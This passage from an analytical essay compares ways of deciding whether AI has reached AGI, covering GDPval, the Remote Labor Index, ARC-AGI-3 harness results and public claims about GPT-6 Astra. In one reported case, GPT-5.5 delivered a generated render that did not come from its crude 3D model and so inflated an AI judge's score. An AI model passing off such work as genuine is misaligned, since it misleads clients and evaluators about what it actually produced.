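The specialist cannot come first under either set of weights, because few people earn a living by working out protein structures. It would average only 5 even without the cap. The even assistant narrowly leads the uneven system when memory has 55% of the weight, but it never beats a person at anything, so it has made no progress under the charter's rule.

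If the uneven system learned to operate a computer better than people do, it would outperform them in domains that make up 84% of the value under the first tester's weights and 44% under the second's. The first tester would then have to accept the system despite its memory score of 10, unless it failed to qualify as "autonomous". An assistant that needs a fresh briefing every morning is arguably not highly autonomous, and if so, that requirement would exclude systems with memory this poor.

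### GDPval

OpenAI has also built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of economically valuable work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers picked the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. They had GPT-4o classify every task that the Department of Labor lists for an occupation, and counted the occupation as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

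Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet. On average, a professional needs about seven hours to complete one.

For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a human's work with the models' work without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because models' work has recognisable features, such as Grok occasionally referring to itself by name.

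When the benchmark launched, experts rated 47.6% of the products of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the human's. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had won 50% and tied 21%, so whether it "outperforms" people at most of these tasks depends on how ties are counted.

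A 60% win rate against an expert doesn't show how many tasks a model is better at. The model could have a 60% chance of winning on every task, which would make it better than the expert at all of them, or it could always win on 60% of the tasks and always lose on the rest.

Patwardhan and colleagues used wages to choose the occupations but not to weight them. Each occupation has five of the 220 public tasks, whatever its share of the economy. They estimated each task's dollar value by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median wage. These values range from $12.59 to $4,114.20, but every task counts the same in the win rate. The weighting is therefore close to that of *A Definition of AGI*, but applied to occupations instead of cognitive domains.

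The win rate also reveals little about autonomy. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts, so an attempt took about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate was 39%. If an expert reviews every attempt and redoes the ones that fall short, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The saving is only 11%, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that this leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. They also gave GPT-5 prompts less than half as long, without hints about where to find data or how to approach the problem. Its work got worse because it struggled to work out the context, something office workers do every day.

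For newer models, the published comparisons are mostly with other models. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval tasks itself and computes Elo ratings, which Brand and Burnham say do not use the human-made work products. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on the second version, over 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. These ratings rank the two models but can't be used to tell whether either outperforms people.

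### The Remote Labor Index

The other prominent test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses complete commissions. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI recruited 358 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork and bought examples of their past work. After several rounds of checks and some additions from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, including animations, architectural plans, product designs, music and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

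An AI agent gets a client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three evaluators then compare it with a freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues report both the share of projects completed, which weights all projects equally, and the dollars earned, which weights each project by its price. At launch in October 2025 the results were as follows, with the number of projects worked out from the shares:

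| Agent | Projects completed | Share of projects | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Weighting by price cuts every agent's share by at least half, because the projects they completed were cheaper than average. It also puts GPT-5 ahead of Grok 4, which completed more projects. With totals this small, one expensive success can change the order, so the reversal is poor evidence about which agent is better.

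Scores have risen quickly since. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* in July that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives it 15.8%, ahead of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better testing conditions may explain part of the rise, since agents originally had one hour per project and now have up to 24, along with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises drafts before delivery. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers had extended the time and installed more software, so better models probably account for most of the gain.

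The testers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It was accurate on the earlier models used to calibrate it, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests how a judge could be fooled. Asked to design a bathroom and render the result, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that did not come from it. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice.

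### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of GDPval comparisons, while a version with a lower reasoning setting completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The difference in settings can hardly explain such a large gap. Both tests judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, so the standard doesn't explain it either.

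Length alone doesn't seem to explain the gap in success rates between the freelance projects and GDPval tasks. The projects take about four times as long, and on the O-ring view of production, one bad step can ruin a whole project. But four steps in a row, each with a 74% chance of success, would still all succeed 30% of the time. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' success on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Success does fall with length on GDPval, where results are best on tasks that take people under two hours.

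The kind of product matters more. GDPval tasks mostly call for research and writing, and usually produce text or an office document. Freelance projects call for video, sound and 3D models, which current systems are much worse at making and checking. In the launch evaluations, one agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Overall, 46% of deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, with some having more than one fault.

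Task selection pushed the two scores further apart. The index had to show every product in a web viewer, so it left out back-end programming, which is probably among the models' strengths. It also left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and including that work would probably lower the scores. GDPval left out tasks that depend on confidential data, special software or conversation, which removed much of what makes office work awkward to hand over.

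Neither test measures "most economically valuable work". American wages total well over $10 trillion a year, and GDPval's occupations earn less than a third of that, so a perfect score would still fall short of the charter's definition. Brand and Burnham think even perfect scores on both tests would change how professionals work without replacing them. People would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

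Results for newer models on a third test fall between the two. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes as state of the art in professional work, comes fourth with 42.6%, four tasks behind Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 passed one more task than Astra but has a lower average score, 71.6% against 73.1%. The order of Astra and Opus 5.5 therefore depends on whether they are ranked by pass rate or average score, even before the tasks are weighted by value.

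### What prices leave out

Wages depend on how scarce a skill is as well as on how much the work needs it. Almost every job requires remembering yesterday's conversation, but no employer pays extra for it because nearly everyone can do it. A tester who derives weights from wage differences between jobs would therefore give memory almost none. AI systems are unusual in lacking abilities that all people share, and wages reflect the value of those abilities least accurately.

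Weights based on prices also leave out work that nobody sells, such as looking after one's own children. Statisticians can fill this gap by pricing unpaid work at what a hired worker, such as a nanny, would cost, and a tester could do the same. Physical work has a price, and the charter's wording includes it, but GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave it out. Weights based on wages also leave out tasks that no person could do before. AlphaFold has predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, far more than biologists could have afforded to determine by experiment, and a weight based on what structural biologists earn would miss most of that value.

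In their Levels of AGI paper, Morris and colleagues raise a related objection to the charter's definition, which is that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no well-defined economic value. They grant that the market may reward these abilities indirectly, through sales of books and films or the success of a chief executive, but doubt that economic value captures all of intelligence. They add that a system creates value only when somebody deploys it, and law or custom can prevent the deployment of a capable system.

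Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors make the opposite complaint, that something can be valuable without being intelligent, and give the example of the iPhone, which earns billions of dollars. This is a strong objection to any definition based on revenue or profit. It is weaker against the charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most kinds of paid work, because an iPhone doesn't outperform them at any. *A Definition of AGI* avoids the problem by setting out to define human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". Its standard is a single well-educated adult, which is far lower than the charter's, since no individual could outperform the specialists in most occupations.

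### Weights that move

Automation can change the weights. Suppose AI cuts the price of writing by 90% and people buy no more of it. With the first tester's weights, writing drops from 35% of all value to 5%. The uneven system's average then falls from 68.9 to 54.6, and the share of value at which it beats people falls from 40% to 12%, although the system has not changed. If people bought ten times as much writing at the lower price, the weights would stay the same. Depending on how buyers respond, a system could therefore be ranked further from AGI because it had successfully automated work.

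Freelance work may show the beginnings of such a shift. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that the data company Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found fewer postings in 11 of 12 main categories. Writing postings fell by 32% and translation postings by 20%. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, the price range of most projects in the Remote Labor Index. AI may not be the only cause of the fall in postings.

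At the same time, spending has moved towards other work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Huxiu reports that Upwork's figures for early 2026 show 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, but 13% less income per contract. The categories may not match, and both companies benefit from good news about AI-related work. Still, weights based on the 2024 freelance market would already be out of date.

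One reply is to fix the weights at a certain date, as statisticians do when they track the price of a fixed basket of goods. Mazeika and colleagues keep each project at the price the freelancer reported. They then calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the bundle's total falls when each project is counted at the lower of the freelancer's price and the cost of an AI agent that completed it acceptably. At launch, autoflation was close to zero. A fixed bundle gives a stable target, but it slowly stops resembling the work people pay for.

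Mazeika and colleagues also answer the objection that an economic test rewards a collection of narrow skills. Calculators put human calculators out of work, but the workers retrained, and calculators could not do their new jobs. An AI that could automate all current remote work, without having trained specifically for the test, would probably have general skills and could learn new jobs as they appeared. This is plausible for a system that does nearly everything, but less so for one that only just meets a threshold of "most", because the remaining work may need the abilities it lacks.

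### The profit test in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI that their lawyers could apply. The Information reported in December 2024 that under their 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

A profit test removes the need to list domains, choose weights or decide what counts as "most". In effect, it adds up dollars across fields without a cap, so an enormous success in one field can make up for having no ability in any other. The hypothetical specialist could pass by designing a few very profitable drugs, and so could a product like the iPhone. A broadly capable system could fail, because profit depends on competition as well as ability. If three companies sold equally good systems that did half the world's office work, competition might push prices down almost to cost, leaving each with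 little profit.

The profit test removed most of the ambiguity in "most economically valuable work", which matters in a contract that could end one company's access to the other's technology. Some ambiguity remained because the reported wording concerned profits the systems could generate, so someone would have had to judge a forecast of those profits.

The companies later made less depend on the definition. Their October 2025 renegotiation required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, and the panel would presumably have had to settle what "most" meant. They scrapped both the provision and the panel in April 2026. AGI has also become less prominent in OpenAI's statements of purpose. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published that year as less concerned with AGI than the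 2018 charter, and more with the power that AI confers.

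## Public claims that AGI has arrived and the rule each one uses

People keep announcing that AGI has arrived, although the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft no longer depends on whether it has. They seldom explain how they combine a system's abilities into that verdict, so readers usually have to infer the rule from the evidence offered and the weaknesses overlooked.

### Claims from 2023 to early 2026

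In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford published an essay titled *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. Their evidence was the range of tasks language models could do, including some that nobody had directly trained them for. They accepted that the models had many flaws, and compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now remembered as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

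Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026, when he told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He thinks a system has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word of a text, and that people can then ask it to do an open-ended set of things. He adds that today's models can use other programs to make up for their weaknesses.

This rule counts the domains in which a system reaches a low pass mark. If a system needs at least 30 points in four of the five invented domains, the even assistant and the uneven system pass and the specialist fails.

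The claim depends partly on whether skill with language brings other abilities with it. In people it doesn't, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. Even if he is right, the claim also depends on how well a system must do something before it counts, and Morris and colleagues disagree with him about that.

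The economist Tyler Cowen set a higher standard on 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. "I think it is AGI, seriously," he wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He invited readers to ask the model lots of questions, then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. His rule is in effect an informal average over whatever the user happens to ask. If the questions were all about writing and mathematics, the uneven system would average 135, and its failure to remember the conversation the next day would go untested.

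François Chollet had already rejected the AGI label for o3 in December 2024, after an early version scored 75.7% on the first set of ARC puzzles. One of his reasons was that it still failed some very easy tasks, which would not rule out AGI under Cowen's test.

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, subtitled "The evidence is clear". They pointed to results such as GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test and gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, or expertise in every field, because no person has either. In effect, their rule requires enough breadth and depth but allows gaps.

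People who claim that AGI has arrived can fairly point out that most humans would fail a rule that allowed no gaps. But models' gaps differ in kind from people's. A model may solve research problems yet remember nothing of yesterday's conversation, which even a person who can't do algebra remembers. Someone could reasonably excuse only the gaps that healthy adults also have.

### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

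OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented GPT-6 Astra to journalists on 3 September 2026. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He stressed that Astra could control a user's computer to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. He went further in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, quoted by the AGI Society, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

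Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remarks at the launch as a claim about history. The first smartphone lacked most of today's features, but it still began the smartphone era. Brockman similarly expects people to look back in a few years and date AGI to about this time. His prediction includes no threshold that a system must meet, and nobody can check it yet. Bauschard adds that Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI's contractual test for AGI no longer existed, and described AGI as more of a mission or spiritual concept.

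If Brockman was using a rule, it probably gave heavy weight to one ability, operating a computer, because that lets a model do work as well as give advice. Such a rule is close to the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, though he did not claim that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". He did not define AGI, so there is no rule to examine. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and sells the hardware such models run on, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond his statement.

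### What Astra scored on ARC-AGI-3, and under which conditions

The most striking evidence for Brockman's claim was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, where its score depended on whether it could keep its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize tested Astra with two different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the reasoning, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

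ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness but hardly any with the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Since a model at that setting presumably has little hidden reasoning to preserve, keeping the rest of the conversation may matter just as much as keeping the reasoning. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for its best run compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness. On the games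 Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, each the best of six results. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, citing Fortune, reports that the draft OpenAI gave journalists before the launch listed 98.6%, while the published page listed 99.9%. The different effort settings may explain this change. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed it and other changes to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under slightly different conditions in search of the highest score. Picking the best effort setting raised this score by only 1.3 points, far less than the change of harness did.

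### Which system the two figures rank

The Standard score is for Astra with its own notes, and the Provider Adapter score is for Astra combined with OpenAI's software for managing its memory. The case for crediting Astra with the Provider Adapter score is stronger than the case for crediting an assistant with folding proteins when it calls AlphaFold. AlphaFold gives the assistant a skill it lacked, while the Provider Adapter supplies no knowledge of the games and lets the model keep its own earlier thoughts, as a human player does without help.

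ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. A common interface is also the only fair way to compare companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, where the previous record was 30.2%, by Claude Opus 5, according to the Argentine news site Infobae.

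Astra's result of using fewer actions than people on 96% of the levels also comes from the Provider Adapter. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. This excludes people who failed, so the baseline is somewhat tougher than a typical member of the public would set. Astra at maximum effort used about half as many actions per level as the baseline on average. This supports the claim that Astra with OpenAI's memory features learns these games as efficiently as people do, which is still remarkable.

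In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In an endorsement on OpenAI's launch page, its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. But the foundation wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games in its tests have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, so a perfect score covers only a small part of "any skill". Mike Knoop, an ARC Prize co-founder, thinks the largest remaining gap is invention, and ARC-AGI-4 will focus on it.

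### Astra's other scores

The AGI Society and Live Science list further results that OpenAI reported:

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Expert-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| BenchCAD | Reconstructing 3D objects as design code | 95.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | System administration and software engineering | 57.9% |
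| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows across several applications | 41.4% |

These percentages have no common human reference, so 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't mean 41.4% of a person's ability. The scores are still uneven across tests. If ARC-AGI-3 is added as an eighth test, the choice of harness raises the average from 68.1 to 72.7 and the number of tests above 90% from two to three. The lowest score is 41.4 with either harness, and it comes from AutomationBench, whose business workflows are close to the kind of work that Brockman had in mind.

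Astra's results on independent tests were weaker. Live Science reports that it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and behind models from Anthropic and Meta. After Artificial Analysis revised the index on 7 September, Astra tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1. Astra ranked well below Sol's earlier position on a version of GDPval, and did worse than Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. A model can therefore get the highest score yet on one benchmark and do worse than an earlier model on others.

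Measurements of a single weakness can vary widely between tests. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra's rate of invented facts was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for Sol. On Artificial Analysis's test, the rate was 51%, down from 92%. Both are large improvements, but whether Astra counts as reliable depends on how hard the questions are and what rate of invented facts is considered acceptable.

### The AGI Society's comparison

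On 10 September, the AGI Society, which represents researchers who worked on AGI long before the current boom, published a comparison of Astra's public results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It used those tests because neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition or test. The Society starts from the position that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

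The proposals ask for very different things:

- **Conversation.** Turing's imitation game asks whether a machine can pass for a person.
- **Origination.** The Lovelace Test asks for a creation that the system's designers can't account for.
- **Physical and social competence.** The Coffee Test, which the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak inspired, sends a robot into an unfamiliar kitchen to make coffee. The Robot Student Test sends one to university to earn a degree.
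- **Employment.** Nils Nilsson's test asks whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do.
- **Adaptation.** The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test puts an agent through automatically generated environments, in the spirit of Legg and Hutter's formula.

The society also considers the Levels of AGI framework, work on Atari games, robotics, driving and scientific discovery, and the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet.

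The evidence for Astra covers little of this ground. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society lists evidence from earlier GPT models, marked with an asterisk, and it notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. Relying on this older evidence is in tension with the society's own warning that abilities shown by several AI systems aren't necessarily abilities of Astra. Newer models usually keep the skills of older ones, but not always, as Astra's losses to Sol on some benchmarks show.

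The comparison reports results on several tests but gives no rule for combining them. If a system had to pass every test, no system without a body could count as AGI, because one test requires making coffee. If passing any one test were enough, AGI would have arrived years ago, perhaps when a system passed the imitation game. The list also mixes tests with opposite purposes, since the Employment Test rewards skill at known jobs and the Anytime test tries to remove the benefit of prior training.

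### The denials

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus judges by the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. *A Definition of AGI*, which he helped write, includes memory tests that would probably keep Astra from meeting its standard too.

Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities". He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His rule requires an AI to match every human cognitive ability, so one trivial failure is enough to disprove a claim of AGI. Walsh also said that ARC-AGI-3 measures adaptive problem solving and little else, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test for AGI.

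Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejects the verdict for a different reason. She thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by, and she questions why economic value should set the threshold for intelligence. Her objection would apply equally to a confident claim that Astra is not AGI. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term".

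Two founders of AGI research told Musser what they thought today's systems lacked. Joscha Bach wants a far more compact system that learns and reasons better than people do after reading less than they have. Like Chollet, he judges by efficiency, so no list of Astra's skills could meet his standard. Ben Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark. He treats creativity as a requirement, much as someone who faults AI systems for forgetting treats memory.

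### "Barely competent"

The research firm Forrester accepted the claim, using a low bar for AGI. It had published its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra, which makes it hard to argue that it chose a definition to fit the model. It defines AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It expects AGI to arrive in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent.

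Forrester judges that Astra has reached the first stage. Astra builds tools without anyone specifying them, and it learns, but only until the session ends. Collaboration is the weakest of the three abilities, because today's models can clarify a goal through conversation only unreliably and don't adapt to a person's preferences over months. Forrester concludes that AGI is here but "barely competent".

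Forrester's rule is conjunctive, so a system must pass in all three domains, but the pass marks are easy and may be too easy given the definition of AGI. Stage one requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision", whereas the definition requires autonomy across domains. A reader who applies that definition strictly could call stage one a step towards AGI rather than AGI itself.

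Some of Forrester's evidence also needs correcting. Forrester mentions the programs Astra wrote during the games together with its 62.7% score, but Astra wrote them in PRO-LONG, where it could run code. Forrester's claim that earlier models scored only 1% on ARC-AGI-3 was true in the spring, but Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July.

### Newer claims

After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick assessed the model in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledged that this excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

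He then gave the model hard tasks in different fields. It turned a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, apparently without public instructions, and wrote six games for it. When he asked for a business that would earn him $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas and planned a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, based on public agendas from 201 city and county governments. He called the result "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He ran only a few trials, and a business plan doesn't show that the business would earn $20,000 a year.

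Elon Musk announced on 22 November 2026, after the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't say which model he meant and gave no specific evidence in the post. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. LeCun's reply to Musk relied on driving and robotics, which most of the other speakers leave out.

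The table lists the claims and denials. Where a speaker gave no rule, it lists the one that the evidence they cited most naturally suggests.

| Speaker | Domains considered | Pass mark | How weaknesses count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Anything people can ask for in language | A reasonable attempt | Hardly at all | AGI |
| Cowen, 2025 | Whatever the user asks | Smarter than expected | Good answers make up for bad ones | AGI |
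| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Broad range of cognitive tasks | Enough for a person to count as intelligent | Excused, since people have gaps | Human level |
| Brockman, 2026 | Mainly computer use and learning new games | None; history will judge | Not mentioned | Probably AGI |
| Huang, 2026 | None given | None | Not mentioned | AGI |
| ARC Prize | Any skill a human can acquire | Human learning efficiency | Untested skills block the claim | Not established |
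| Marcus | Ten tasks | Eight passes | Two failures allowed | Not AGI |
| Walsh | All human cognitive abilities | Human level | One failure is enough | Not AGI |
| Johnson | None stable enough to use | None | Can't be judged | No basis for the claim |
| Forrester | Learning, collaboration, tool-building | Low, under supervision | Each must pass | AGI, barely competent |
| Mollick | Intellectual tasks on a computer | Most human experts | Tolerated on a minority of tasks | Almost AGI |
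| Musk | Mathematics, apparently | Superhuman | Not mentioned | Superintelligence |
| LeCun | Includes driving and physical skills | What a teenager or child can learn | Block the claim | Not superintelligence |

### Which disagreements are about facts

An opinion article in Infobae sorts uses of "AGI" into three kinds: a system that does well-defined tasks while people watch, one that people can leave alone like an employee with the office keys, and one that surpasses everyone. It argues that people who announce AGI usually mean the first kind, people who deny it mean one of the others, and their apparent dispute about facts is usually about definitions.

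People can accept the same scores and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI and ARC Prize accept the same two figures for ARC-AGI-3, but Brockman sees AGI where the foundation sees a bounded test. Forrester and Marcus could agree that Astra's learning ends with the session, yet Forrester would pass Astra and Marcus wouldn't. Bach could concede that the model has every skill on Agüera y Arcas's list and still object to how much text it needed to learn them.

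Of the three invented systems, the even assistant and the uneven system count as AGI under the argument from breadth. An average over questions about writing and mathematics favours the uneven system. The specialist qualifies if a single superhuman score is enough, and none of the three qualifies under Walsh's rule. These verdicts would still differ if the systems' abilities were measured better.

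Evidence could settle other disagreements. Walsh's position depends on whether someone finds a trivial task that a child can do and Astra can't, and anyone with access to the model can look for one. Goertzel's complaint about creativity would weaken if models kept producing ideas that experts found original. Agüera y Arcas's case depends on whether skill with language brings other abilities along, which is also a factual question.

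Judging an agent's reliability takes both measurement and a decision about how often it must succeed before it can work unsupervised, which depends on the work. In May, the best agent that METR, a non-profit evaluator, had measured with confidence was Claude Opus 4.6. According to Infobae, it completed tasks that take an expert about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only tasks that take 70 minutes at an 80% success rate.

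Mollick, Marcus and Forrester have all said in advance what would count as AGI, so new results could change their verdicts, but it is hard to name a result that would make Huang withdraw his.

### "Super intelligence" by executive order

The United States government has adopted the strongest of these terms, "Super Intelligence", for all AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" (The White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order's stated reason is that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The newspaper describes the aim as improving the technology's poor public image.

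The executive order that renames AI "super intelligence" sets no new threshold. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), it borrows the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law: a machine-based system that can, for objectives people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The definition does not mention human ability, breadth or a pass mark. AlphaFold and a spam filter both qualify because they make predictions. All three invented systems would also count as super intelligence, and the order gives no way to rank them.

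Researchers usually define superintelligence as broad rather than confined to one field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted in Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?*, requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "across virtually all domains". Genewein and colleagues use nearly the same standard and specifically exclude AlphaFold.

A statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" may follow, but only Congress can change the statute. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to send him draft legislation defining the term. The draft had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence, and propose matching changes to other laws. The order doesn't specify whether the draft will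 be public, and no text seems to have appeared by early December.

If Congress replaced the current definition with one like Bostrom's, laws that now cover ordinary AI systems might not cover any existing system. If it changed only the name, the laws would work as before, but "super intelligence" would no longer distinguish a system that outperforms everyone from a spam filter. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence six days before the order, and under the order's definition that ban would cover spam filters.

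For now the order binds only the executive branch. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops standards for AI, quickly adopted the term, and by 30 September 2026 a page it first published in 2017 was titled *Super intelligence*. The same day, according to Infobae, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Companies do not have to change their language, though Trump posted in October that the White House considers people who use the old term "THE ENEMY".

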